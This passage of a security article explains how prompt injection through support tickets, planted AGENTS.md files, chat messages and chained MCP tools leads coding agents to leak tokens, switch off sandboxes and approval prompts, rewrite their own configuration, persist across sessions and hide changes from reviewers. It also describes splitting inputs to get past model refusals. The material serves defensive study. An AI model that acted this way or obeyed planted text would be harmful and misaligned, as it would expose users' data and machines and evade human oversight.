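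Anthropic had archived the server's code on May 29, 2025, but by then developers had copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and did not plan a patch. The code carried a clear notice that it was not meant for production use. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies are probably in production anyway, but it gives no count, and developers often copy code they never run.

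Developers can repair their copies with parameterised queries, which keep user text separate from database commands. This restores the filter in this example but doesn't prevent stored prompt injection, because the database will still store a malicious instruction and return it to the agent. The attacker in the Supabase demonstration used only the support form and didn't need a software flaw.

### How often database attacks succeed

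In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models resist instructions planted in databases and elsewhere. They built a test environment around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and gave the agent 40 MCP tools that worked on simulated data. The environment has 576 attack cases in 11 settings, including 50 database cases based on four user tasks.

In their method, a second language model writes the attack. It plants false information that makes the harmful action look like a necessary part of the user's task, then revises the attack based on how the agent reacts, with up to three attempts per case. The researchers counted a success only if they could confirm from the logs or the final state of the environment that the attack had reached its goal. They gave the same number of attempts to four other attacks, of which one was a direct instruction and the other three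 were more elaborate.

| Model under attack | Direct instruction, database | Best of the three other methods, database | Conartist, database | Conartist, all 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 22% | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 14% | 36% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 16% | 28% | 23% |

The direct instruction failed against all four models in every setting, including databases. The ticket in the Supabase demonstration was an instruction of this kind, so it would probably fail against these models too. Training has made direct instructions much less useful to attackers, but a model that ignores them may still accept false information planted in a record. Against GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Conartist succeeded most often in the database setting. This may be because agents often query a database to check facts and have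 little reason to doubt the results.

Users would often not notice a Conartist attack, because the agents under attack still completed between 87% and 92% of their users' tasks across all settings.

The figures in the table are not leak rates, however. Some attacks aimed to change records, and in one database case the harm was that the agent read a table of API keys, although it recognised the attack afterwards. The database setting had only four user tasks, so the results might differ for other kinds of database work. Rong and colleagues also didn't test the largest current models in that setting.

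The attacking model could also watch the agent work, which outsiders can't do. Rong and colleagues tried reusing its strategies without this feedback. Across the benchmark, the success rate was 3.7% when they changed the goal of the user's task and 2.8% when they assigned tasks at random. A real attacker would probably do better against a support system, because they could practise on their own copy of a popular agent and easily guess that someone will ask for the latest tickets.

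### What Supabase's safeguards stop

Supabase published its response in September 2025. The company first disputed how General Analysis had set up the server. It then accepted that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their live database and have no security team. It agreed that connecting an agent to live data without extra safeguards can leak that data, whoever hosts the database. It said it knew of no report of a customer losing data this way.

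Its safeguards stop different parts of the attack:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Copying secrets into a ticket, or changing anything else in the database | Reading the secrets, which another tool may then send out |
| Project scoping | Access to the company's other projects | Every table in the chosen project |
| Feature groups | Use of tools that the developer has switched off | The database query tool, which was all the attack needed |
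| Warnings wrapped around query results | Some injected instructions | Any instruction that the model follows anyway |
| Approval of each tool call | Queries that the developer notices and rejects | Queries that the developer approves out of habit |
| Connecting only to test data | Theft of real records | Tampering with the test project |

Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at step 5. In this mode, Supabase explains, the server runs every query as a Postgres user with read-only access and disables the other tools that make changes. Because the database itself enforces this limit, a clever query should not get around it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), however, reports a SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's example server for Postgres that let the researchers escape its read-only restriction and run any command. Anthropic had retired that server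 in July 2025, but people were still downloading it 21,000 times a week.

But read-only mode doesn't prevent step 4. The tokens still enter the agent's context, and if the agent also has an email tool or an unguarded web fetch tool, it can send them out by the routes described earlier. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode. Willison credits the company for recommending the setting, but thought in 2025 that its documentation should warn users much more explicitly. Supabase now uses almost exactly this ticket attack as the example in its security advice.

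The wrapping adds an instruction to each query result not to follow commands in the data. Supabase tested it on weaker models, which are easier to trick, and experimented with models that detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". This is expected, because the warning is just more text in the context.

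The safest option on the list is to keep agents away from real data altogether. It is also the option people are most likely to ignore, because the problem they want to solve is often in the live database.

### How the product has changed

When Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the server that October, users who logged in had to grant an agent either all permissions or none. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that since October 6, 2026, the server has checked each tool call against the permissions of the agent's access token. A developer can limit a token to certain projects and to reading only. Database queries made with these limited tokens are read-only unless the developer has explicitly allowed writing.

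This makes the safe setting the default for anyone who uses the new tokens. But the permissions Firerun describes apply to a project's whole database rather than to single tables, so a token that lets an agent read support tickets presumably also lets it read the keys stored in the same database.

Combining tools also created a gap in the new permissions. Supabase lets developers test changes on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and then merge them into the live version. An agent whose token covered only development branches could still change the live project by merging a branch into it. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that Supabase began blocking these merges on November 12. The fix doesn't apply to the older type of token.

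A later version of the documentation, which appears on Snap's website as *Supabase MCP Server*, describes another safeguard, in which the server can ask the user to confirm commands it recognises as destructive. This might not have helped in the support case, where the agent only read one table and added a row to another. Some applications can also answer these confirmation requests automatically. The same version advises developers to connect to live data only when a task requires it, with read-only mode and project scoping on, whereas earlier advice was never to connect to it.

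*Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes the change that comes closest to fixing the cause of the 2025 leak. A separate product now lets app makers offer their customers an MCP server on which each tool call runs as the signed-in user, so row-level security applies to the agent as it does to that user. If a support worker's agent used such a server, a malicious ticket could not get it to open the token table. The ticket might still get the agent to copy other customers' messages into the attacker's ticket, because the support worker is allowed to read those messages and to reply.

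## Web content and file writing: planted instructions that persist

A malicious support ticket stays dangerous as long as it is in the database, whereas text from a web page usually drops out of an agent's context when the session ends. But if the text gets into a file that agents read before they start work, it can influence later sessions too. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reported finding such a file on a customer's computer.

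### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Developers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run the project's tests. Codex reads this file before it does any work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own version called CLAUDE.md.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was running. None of the package's code ran, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

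The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then showed one way it could have happened. They built a web page that saves a file named AGENTS.md to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. Browsers have long allowed such downloads, which do little harm as long as the operating system won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it. Text files don't get this check. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. A web page could have planted the customer's file, but there is no evidence that one did.

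Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. With their web page in front of it, the whole attack goes like this:

1. The user visits the page, and the browser saves AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder.
2. Later, the user starts Codex in that folder, perhaps to tidy it up, and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
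3. Codex reads what looks like a long set of engineering guidelines. A section near the end asks it to set up some tools before starting on the user's task.
4. Codex adds an MCP server called "project tools" to its own configuration file. The command that is supposed to start this server installs the malicious package.
5. Codex's sandbox blocks network access, so Codex starts a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off.
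6. All projects on the computer share this configuration file, so the attacker's command runs again each time the user starts Codex, even for unrelated work.

The "server" doesn't have to offer the agent any tools. It only has to be on the list of programs that Codex starts.

The customer's file may have been a clumsy attempt. David notes that function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the file used a macOS program to launch the installation. The package might have done little damage on a Mac, but an attacker could easily name a different package.

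### How often the agents obeyed

Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The figure therefore shows how reliably Codex followed the instructions in the file, but gives little evidence of how well the malware works.

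This rate is surprising because the direct instructions that Rong and colleagues planted in databases and other tool results failed every time, including against GPT-5.4. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Weizman and Samet found that Codex refuses a short request to install the package, whereas the planted file contains 13 kilobytes of mundane text. The type of file probably matters too. Developers train models to be wary of instructions in web pages and database records, but an agent is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, so an attacker who can write that file may not have to overcome this training.

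Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different attack for it. In their CLAUDE.md, they told the agent to save a small change to the project's settings, which they described as the address of the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses if it looks wrong, but it complied about half the time.

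Each redirected request carried the user's login token. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the researchers used a captured token with Anthropic's real service and gained access as that user, without running any malicious code. Their server could also answer in place of the model, so in the next session the attacker could tell the agent to run commands. The researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth of attempts.

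News reports differ on what the "half" refers to. Markovic and KIberblick report it for the settings change, while VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports it for running code. The two figures could be close, because the attacker controls the agent's next session once the change is in place. Neither figure allows a fair comparison with Codex, since the two agents faced different files with different instructions.

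Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, so the share of individual users who do this may differ. VPNLab adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there, but it is hard to say how common this is without the total number of sessions.

A user can also be exposed without starting the agent in Downloads. KIberblick points out that since September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files when there is no CLAUDE.md, and that it also looks in every folder above the current one. If someone unpacks a project inside Downloads and runs Claude Code there, it would load a planted file from Downloads.

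### Two ways to get web text onto the disk

In the Downloads attack, the browser writes the file and the agent only reads it, so requiring the agent to ask before writing files wouldn't keep the planted file off the computer. It might stop the later change to the settings, though. Users can protect themselves by setting the browser to ask before each download and by starting agents only in project folders they know.

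The agent can also write the file itself, following instructions injected into a page it fetches or a message it reads. The attacker then doesn't need the browser to download anything, and the file can end up anywhere the agent has permission to write, including the user's real projects. In this case, the best place for a safeguard is the file-writing tool.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of this route by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University. They turned six issues from two real open-source projects into 696 malicious variants, then asked coding agents to fix the issues. Attacks aimed at AGENTS.md succeeded 79% of the time. Fixing an issue is an ordinary request, and an agent can't do it without reading the issue.

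The two routes can also overlap. According to Forever Security, about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. If an agent visits a hostile page while the user is away, the browser may save the file without anyone seeing the notification.

### Files that programs and agents trust later

Most files on a computer are of little use to this kind of attacker. A false sentence in a saved report may mislead a reader, but it doesn't give anyone control of the agent. The valuable files are those that an agent, or a program around it, will later read as instructions or settings:

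| Type of file | When it takes effect | What the attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | The agent reads it at the start of a session | Standing instructions that the model tends to follow |
| Tool configuration (the list of MCP servers) | The harness starts every server on the list | A program of the attacker's choice runs at each start |
| Approval settings | The harness consults them before a tool call | Tool calls go ahead without the user's permission |
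| Connection settings | The harness uses them for each request to the model | The user's requests and login token go to the attacker |
| Startup scripts and editor tasks | The computer or the code editor runs them, for example when a project opens | The attacker's code runs even if no agent is in use |

The instruction file is the only one of these that works only if a model follows it each time. Ordinary software reads the others and does what they specify. Even if an injection works just one time in twenty, a single success in changing the tool configuration means the attacker's program will start every time from then on. Switching to a model that resists injections perfectly would not help a user whose configuration had already been changed.

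Attackers already use startup files without involving an agent. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file in a folder that looked like a coding challenge. When someone opens the folder, a code editor such as VS Code processes the file, whose task is to download code from the web and run it. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a group already being tracked. Security software had failed to detect the file for several days. If an agent can write such a file, the attacker no longer needs to trick anyone into downloading the folder.

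Protecting a fixed list of sensitive files helps, but agents also take guidance from ordinary documents. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack that used a project's README, the introductory text found in nearly every code project. The README recommended running a security checker before submitting changes. When a user asked for a security test, the agent treated the checker as part of the job and ran it, which launched the attacker's program. Claude Code warns users about unfamiliar folders that contain certain configuration files, but the README didn't trigger a warning.

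### The 2025 flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Two flaws from 2025 show how an agent can be led to change its own settings. Both have a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

The Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54135, arose because Cursor's agent needed permission to edit an existing settings file but not to create a new one. If a project had no list of MCP servers yet, the agent could write one, and Cursor would start the servers on it. The research group Aim Labs demonstrated the attack with Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker posts a message in a public channel, and the user asks Cursor to summarise the channel. The agent follows the instruction in the message and writes a server list containing the attacker's command, which Cursor then runs. The vulnerability register lists version 1.3.9 as the first with a fix.

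Aim Labs planted its instructions in a chat message. Another attacker might use a web page to much the same effect, because any tool that brings in text from strangers can also bring in planted instructions.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, let attackers turn off the agent's approval prompts. Copilot could write files in the project folder without permission, and it saved its changes to disk immediately. One of those files could contain an experimental setting that approved all tool calls automatically. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could get Copilot to turn this setting on, which let the attacker have it run commands on the computer. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

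In both products, the approval step for running commands worked as designed. The products were vulnerable because the agent could write to the files that determined what needed approval or which programs would start.

Other coding agents have had similar flaws. Lee and colleagues tested eight for *Takedown* and could run commands of their choice on five of them without the user's approval. Their count covers every route to running a command, so it doesn't show how many of the agents would let an injected instruction overwrite a settings file. Hyrax (2026) cites a more specific count by AppSentinels, which had found the same sequence in at least eight major coding tools by July 2026: outside text reaches the agent, the agent treats it as an instruction and changes a configuration file, the change weakens a safeguard, and commands run.

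### What changes when an injection persists

An instruction from a web page may disappear when the harness summarises a long conversation. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, notes that the content of AGENTS.md survives this step, and that people rarely review the file as carefully as they review the settings of automated builds.

An agent also reads a planted instruction file again in each session, so it may eventually follow even an instruction that agents rarely follow. The user's task changes between sessions, and the instruction may fit one task better than another.

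The harm can also spread to other projects. Codex's configuration applies to the whole computer, so a session in the Downloads folder can compromise later work on a company's main product. The Claude Code attack changed only one project's settings, but the stolen login token works from anywhere. Rehberger warned that an agent like Copilot could copy the injected text into other projects, where it would reach other developers' agents.

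When planted instructions persist in files, it's harder to judge a set of tools by looking at one session. Suppose a user browses the web with an agent that has no access to secrets, and later opens a private project with an agent that can't fetch web pages. Each session seems safe by Willison's trifecta rule, but if the first agent can write a file that the second reads as instructions, untrusted text from a website can enter the second agent's context and reach the private project, even though that agent never went online. To apply the rule properly, a user has to ask who could have written the files an agent reads, as well as which tools it has.

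Such an attack may be hard to trace. By the time the harm occurs, the web page may be gone, and the log of the harmful session shows an agent following a local file. Forever Security had the planted file but couldn't find out where it came from.

An attacker can also use the file to hide what the agent is doing. In an NVIDIA demonstration summarised by daily.dev, a compromised software library checks whether it is running inside Codex and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md file. The instructions in that file direct the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's programs and not to mention the delay when describing its changes. A second injection, in the code comments, targets the agent that summarises proposed changes for reviewers. A developer who relied on those summaries would probably miss the delay.

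Deleting the planted file doesn't undo the damage. VPNLab advises users to remove unfamiliar servers and addresses from the agent's settings by hand and to replace their login tokens, since a stolen token keeps working. Forever Security says anyone who finds function-color installed should treat the whole computer as compromised.

### Whether there is anything for vendors to fix

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers intended. VPNLab reports that neither company commented on the research, and that both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder.

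Vendors have responded similarly to other reports. In February 2026, researchers reported that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask the user to trust a folder once and then trust it in every later session, even if its contents have changed. Antunovic, in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, reports that all three companies closed the report without a fix. OpenAI also concluded that NVIDIA's attack added little to the risk of an ordinary compromised library. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's attack, because a malicious library can already run code on the computer. It doesn't apply to the Downloads attack, because a web page normally can't run anything outside the browser, so the agent gives the page's author a power they didn't have before.

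"Nothing to patch" also seems too strong for the second half of the attack, in which the agent rewrites its own configuration. Cursor and Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability in 2025 and fixed it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic shipped three patches against injection through configuration files in the six months to July 2026. A vendor can let an agent follow AGENTS.md and still require a person's approval before it adds servers, changes the address it connects to or switches off its sandbox.

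Companies that don't want to wait for such changes can monitor the files. NVIDIA recommends security software that protects AGENTS.md from tampering and reports unexpected edits. This should catch edits to a file in a known project, but a new file in Downloads is harder to recognise as suspicious because new files arrive there all the time.

Agents could also ask for approval of a file's contents instead of trusting the whole folder. In July 2025, Cursor began asking for approval again whenever an entry in its tool configuration changed, after the security company Check Point showed that an attacker could replace an approved server with a malicious one. The same rule for instruction files would interrupt developers more often, because teams edit these files regularly, but it would have made the user of the Downloads folder look at a file they hadn't written.

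## File writing and command execution: why checking tools one by one fails

A planted settings file does harm when another program reads it. An attacker can use a file in much the same way to get past a tool that screens commands. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an MCP server with this weakness. They found it with SCAN-MCP, a program they built to search servers for flaws, including those that appear only when an agent uses several tools.

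### A filter that doesn't look inside files

The server offers two tools. One runs commands on the computer but rejects any that contain a term from a list of dangerous operations, such as deleting files. The other writes text to a file. A reviewer who checked each tool separately would find a safeguard in the first and no way to run commands in the second.

The attack takes two calls:

1. The attacker gets the agent to write a script (a file of commands) that contains a forbidden operation.
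2. The attacker gets the agent to run the script. The filter sees only a request to run a certain file and lets it through. The computer then carries out everything in the script.

The filter works as written, but it checks only the command itself, and an agent that can create files can put a dangerous operation in a file instead.

In this study, the attacker is a remote user, such as a customer of a hosted service, who can talk to the agent or call its tools. An outsider could try to trigger the same two calls through prompt injection, but Zha and colleagues didn't measure how often a model would comply.

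The user's own request can also lead to this sequence. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a script and runs it. If an attacker wrote the script, their code runs on the user's computer. Each step is a sensible part of the task, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to do anything the user didn't ask for.

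### Opening a page, clicking a button and uploading a file

Zha and colleagues found another chain in a server that lets agents operate a web browser. It uses three tools:

1. The agent opens a page that belongs to the attacker.
2. It clicks the page's button for choosing a file.
3. It calls the upload tool with the location of a private file on the user's computer.

In the researchers' test, the file reached the attacker's site because opening pages and clicking determined who received it, and the upload tool accepted files from outside the user's project. Checking each tool separately can miss this danger, since opening pages and clicking seem to affect only the browser, and an upload tool is supposed to upload files.

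The vendor first replied that the problem was outside the project's declared security scope. About two weeks later, it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file locations. The first reply is understandable, because no single tool had malfunctioned, but the later patch suggests that the report was still useful.

Zha and colleagues describe the server as widely used but don't name it. It may be Microsoft's Playwright server. Glama's directory entry *browser_file_upload* lists an upload tool for that server with the same name as the one in the study. NewReleases' release notes, *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, describe a new default that limits uploads to the user's workspace folders. This evidence is circumstantial, since other servers could have made a similar change.

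This kind of limit reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. An agent can still upload a secret stored inside the workspace, and Playwright's *File Upload* documentation explains how users can switch the limit off. Developers can also implement the limit badly. OSV's security advisory *CVE-2026-53766* describes a server that checked whether a file was in the workspace but not where symbolic links led, so its upload tool could follow a link out of the workspace and send a private file to the web page that was open. Lee and colleagues had found the same mistake in most of the coding agents they tested.

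### Why program analysis finds no link

Programs that search code for security flaws often build a call graph, a map of which functions call each other. They then follow data along the map, for example from a web form to a database command. This works in ordinary software because the calls are written in the code.

The command tool and the file-writing tool have no such link. Neither function calls the other, and the model can call either one at any time. They are connected only while the agent is running, when the model calls one after the other and the script passes between them on disk. Even a call graph built from the complete source code of both tools would show no connection between them.

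Zha and colleagues list links through shared databases and browser state, as well as through files, settings and the conversation. In the upload case, the link is the open page, because the upload tool sends the file to whichever page is waiting for one.

The researchers ran three existing scanners on 100 servers, and none reported a chain. As configured for the test, each scanner examined one tool at a time. A language model that read the servers' code reported eight chains, six of which were real. A reader who understands what the tools are for can therefore spot some links that don't appear in the code.

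### How SCAN-MCP looks for chains

SCAN-MCP combines a language model's guesses with fixed rules that throw out implausible ones:

1. It finds each tool in a server's code and collects the functions that do the tool's work. The model suggests which function belongs to which tool, and the program checks the suggestion against the code.
2. The model lists each tool's sources and sinks and cites the code that supports its answer.
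3. For each ordered pair of tools on the server, the model considers two kinds of link. In a data-flow link, the first tool's output or side effect could feed the second. In an enablement link, the first tool could create a condition that the second needs. SCAN-MCP connects the tools with an arrow if it finds either.
4. It follows the arrows to build chains. A chain must start with a tool that takes in untrusted input and end with one that can affect the server or expose it to the network. It must include at least one data-flow arrow and can contain at most four different tools.
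5. For each remaining chain, the model drafts a test with the calls to make and a visible effect to look for, such as a new file. A chain with a usable draft becomes a report.

In the filter example, data flow connects writing the script to running it. Enablement matters more in the upload case, where opening the page and clicking the button carry no private data but make the theft possible.

The limit of four tools keeps the search manageable. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs, 9,240 ordered triples and 175,560 ordered sequences of four. Most of these never become chains, because the model rejects most of the possible links between tools. In the sample of 100 servers, it rejected 79% of those it considered. The limit also prevents SCAN-MCP from finding a chain that needs five tools. This is more likely to matter on large servers than on the majority, which have fewer than ten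 tools.

### What the scan found

The researchers collected servers from GitHub and four online directories between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates and entries without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP couldn't match about 11% of the tools to their code, so it left them out. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) described chains.

To find out how many reports were correct, the researchers drew a sample of 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them on isolated virtual machines. They confirmed a report only if the predicted effect occurred. The same sample served for the comparison with other scanners:

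| Method | Chains confirmed / reported | Single-tool flaws confirmed / reported |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 19 / 20 | 105 / 130 |
| Language model reading the code | 6 / 8 | 58 / 118 |
| A.I.G (Tencent) | 0 / 0 | 70 / 191 |
| Semgrep | 0 / 0 | 27 / 141 |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

A correct report of an attack through a chain of tools could still mislead if the last tool were dangerous by itself. The researchers therefore repeated the 19 confirmed attacks using only the last tool, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges. They also tried repeated and encoded inputs. The last tool alone reproduced the effect in none of the 19 cases. This is good evidence that the earlier steps mattered and that a reviewer who tested only the last tool would have missed the flaw.

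Nine of the 20 reported chains had three or four tools, but the researchers didn't test whether shorter versions would have worked, so some steps may have been unnecessary.

### What the numbers leave out

The 27,123 reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and multiplying them by the sample's success rate would not give a reliable estimate. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full scan but none of the 20 in the sample.

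Some reports probably describe the same underlying problem. When the researchers grouped chain reports with the same final tool and type of flaw, the total fell from 8,422 to 6,848. They didn't establish how many distinct flaws there are.

SCAN-MCP also misses real chains. A version without some of its filters found eight more in the same 100 servers, although most of the chains it reported were false. The sample therefore contained at least 27 real chains, and the full version found 19 of them.

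The largest omission is chains that run across servers, which the researchers left for future work. People commonly connect several servers to one agent. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the theft that began with a social media post used three servers.

*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes an attack that combines two servers. Cyata found three flaws in the server that lets agents use Git, a program that tracks changes to a code project stored in a repository. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) outlines how an attacker could use these flaws together with the Filesystem server, which can write files. An injected instruction gets the agent to set up a repository and change its settings file, and Git then runs the attacker's code.

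With the Git server alone, an attacker could still delete files or bring private ones into the agent's context, but Cyata lists running code as possible only when the agent also has the Filesystem server. Unlike the command filter, the Git server had clear programming mistakes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), for example, records that the tool for creating repositories accepted any folder the server could reach. A careful review could have found these mistakes, but a reviewer who didn't know what other tools the agent had would have underestimated the harm.

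The maintainers removed that tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that Anthropic released fixes in December 2025, and that Cyata advised users to install the update and review which servers they combine.

### How large a share of flaws involve several tools

The two large studies differ widely on how often a vulnerability needs more than one tool. The share was 83% of the vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues confirmed and 15% (19 of 124) of SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings.

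Part of the difference probably arises because Wu and colleagues tested complete agent applications with about 50 tools each, which offer far more combinations than a typical MCP server. They also counted differently. Their 365 vulnerabilities ended in at most 199 tools, because only 199 had a dangerous operation that an input could reach. Several vulnerabilities must therefore end in the same tool, and fixing that tool might remove all of those.

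The method also shows what an agent's tools make possible rather than what is likely in normal use. ChainFuzzer generated a request to lead the agent through a chosen chain, then revised it until the agent completed the chain five times in a row. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from a malicious user. The other 140 involved outside content such as web pages, which is the main concern for someone who trusts their own users.

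The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which often refused openly harmful inputs. ChainFuzzer then disguised these inputs, for example by splitting them into harmless-looking pieces that a later step put back together. In a test on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, this raised the success rate from 18% to 89% of attempts. The 89% overstates how well the method works in general, since it had already worked on these cases. Splitting an input gets past the model's refusals much as a script gets past the command filter, because the harmful content isn't complete when the check runs.

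### Safe sets that become unsafe when joined

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, March 2026) sets out a simple mathematical model of such cases. In the model, an agent has a set of capabilities, and rules determine what it can gain from them. For example, a rule might be that an agent able to both write scripts and run files can carry out forbidden operations.

The closure of a set *A* of capabilities, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can reach from *A*. An algorithm can compute it by starting with *A*, adding the results of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeating until no rule adds anything new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from a chosen list of forbidden outcomes.

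Spera's theorem is that two sets, *A* and *B*, can each be safe while their union, *A* ∪ *B*, which contains everything in either set, is unsafe.

One rule is enough to prove that checking tools one by one fails. Suppose that capabilities *a* and *b* together produce a forbidden outcome *f*. An agent with only one of them can't use the rule, so cl({*a*}) = {*a*} and cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, which are both safe. But cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}, which is unsafe. In the example with the filter, *a* is writing a script, *b* is running a file, and *f* is the forbidden operation.

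The theorem depends on rules with more than one condition. If each rule had a single condition, the closure of two joined sets would contain only what each set could reach separately, so joining safe sets would always be safe. Spera writes that any system with joint conditions will have this problem, which is slightly too strong, because the joint condition also has to lead to something forbidden that the agent couldn't reach otherwise.

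### Three safe pairs and an unsafe triple

The same calculation works for Willison's lethal trifecta. Let *U* stand for reading untrusted input, *P* for reading private data and *S* for sending data out. The only forbidden outcome is a leak, *L*, and the only rule is that *U*, *P* and *S* together produce *L*.

| Capabilities | Closure | What an attacker can achieve | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U*, *P* | *U*, *P* | Can get the agent to read secrets, but the agent can't send them | Yes |
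| *U*, *S* | *U*, *S* | Can get the agent to send messages, but it has no secrets | Yes |
| *P*, *S* | *P*, *S* | Can't get any instructions to the agent | Yes |
| *U*, *P*, *S* | *U*, *P*, *S*, *L* | Can get the agent to read secrets and send them out | No |

"Safe" here means only that the agent can't leak private data. An agent with *U* and *S* might still send spam, which would count as unsafe if spam were on the list of forbidden outcomes.

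Suppose a company tests three tools, each with one of these capabilities. It tests them separately and in every pair, and finds no leak. An agent with all three can still leak data, and the earlier tests would not have detected this.

*Safety as Computation* (2026) calculates that if a forbidden outcome requires *k* conditions together, there are at least 2^(*k* − 1) − 1 ways to join two safe sets into an unsafe one. With three conditions, there are three: adding *U* to an agent with *P* and *S*, adding *P* to one with *U* and *S*, or adding *S* to one with *U* and *P*. Allowing the sets to overlap adds three more. For example, a research agent with *U* and *P* and an office agent with *P* and *S* may each be safe, but merging them would create the trifecta.

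### How much the theorem adds

The rules are Horn clauses, a standard form of if-then statement in logic, and Spera acknowledges that their connection to this kind of model is "classical". The paper's claimed contribution is to show that the model is exactly equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. This lets developers use existing Datalog methods, for instance to update a safety check when they add a tool instead of rerunning it from scratch.

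The theorem also won't surprise anyone who already uses the trifecta rule. It is more useful as an objection to how companies often approve software, which is to check each component and assume that approved components are safe together. The proof shows that this assumption can fail even if every check was perfect.

The model has two limitations that matter in practice. It only lets capabilities accumulate, so it doesn't directly cover a system that cuts off network access once the agent has read a stranger's text. It also doesn't account for probability, so a closure contains every action the agent could take, including those a well-trained agent would nearly always refuse.

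Spera reports that 42.6% of recorded agent sessions involved joint conditions. The original analysis covered 900 sessions from two public collections of tool-use tasks, with a share of 47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other. An automated rule identified the joint conditions. People checked a tenth of the sessions and largely agreed with one another, but the analysis had no independent measure of how often the rule was wrong, and a repeat on two other collections was still pending. *Capability Safety as Datalog* instead attributes the 42.6% figure to a telecom system with 12 capabilities and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

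Whichever description is right, 42.6% is not the share of dangerous sessions. A joint condition can be harmless, as when an agent needs both a customer's address and an order number to arrange a delivery. The figure suggests that joint conditions are common in ordinary work, so a safety check that ignores them misses a normal part of how agents use tools.

### What a list of pairs can miss

A list of dangerous pairs would include the command tool with the file-writing tool. But it can miss the trifecta when three separate tools supply the three capabilities, because no two of them are enough for a leak. The catalogue of pairings at the start includes web fetching with file reading, but on the condition that they lead to theft only "once any channel carries the contents out", which in effect adds a third member to the pair.

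A single tool can, however, supply more than one capability. An unguarded web fetch tool, for example, supplies both *U* and *S*. To use a list of pairs properly, a company has to know everything each tool can do, including things its name doesn't suggest.

Banning every pair of tools that forms part of a dangerous triple, to make the list safer, would block some useful and fairly safe agents. For the trifecta, it would rule out an agent that reads web pages and private files but can't send anything. The list would still lack an explanation of what makes the full combination dangerous.

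Dangerous combinations of more than two tools may be common. In SCAN-MCP's full scan, about 60% of the chain reports involved three or four tools. Some of these chains may contain a pair that is dangerous by itself, so a list of dangerous pairs might miss less than 60%.

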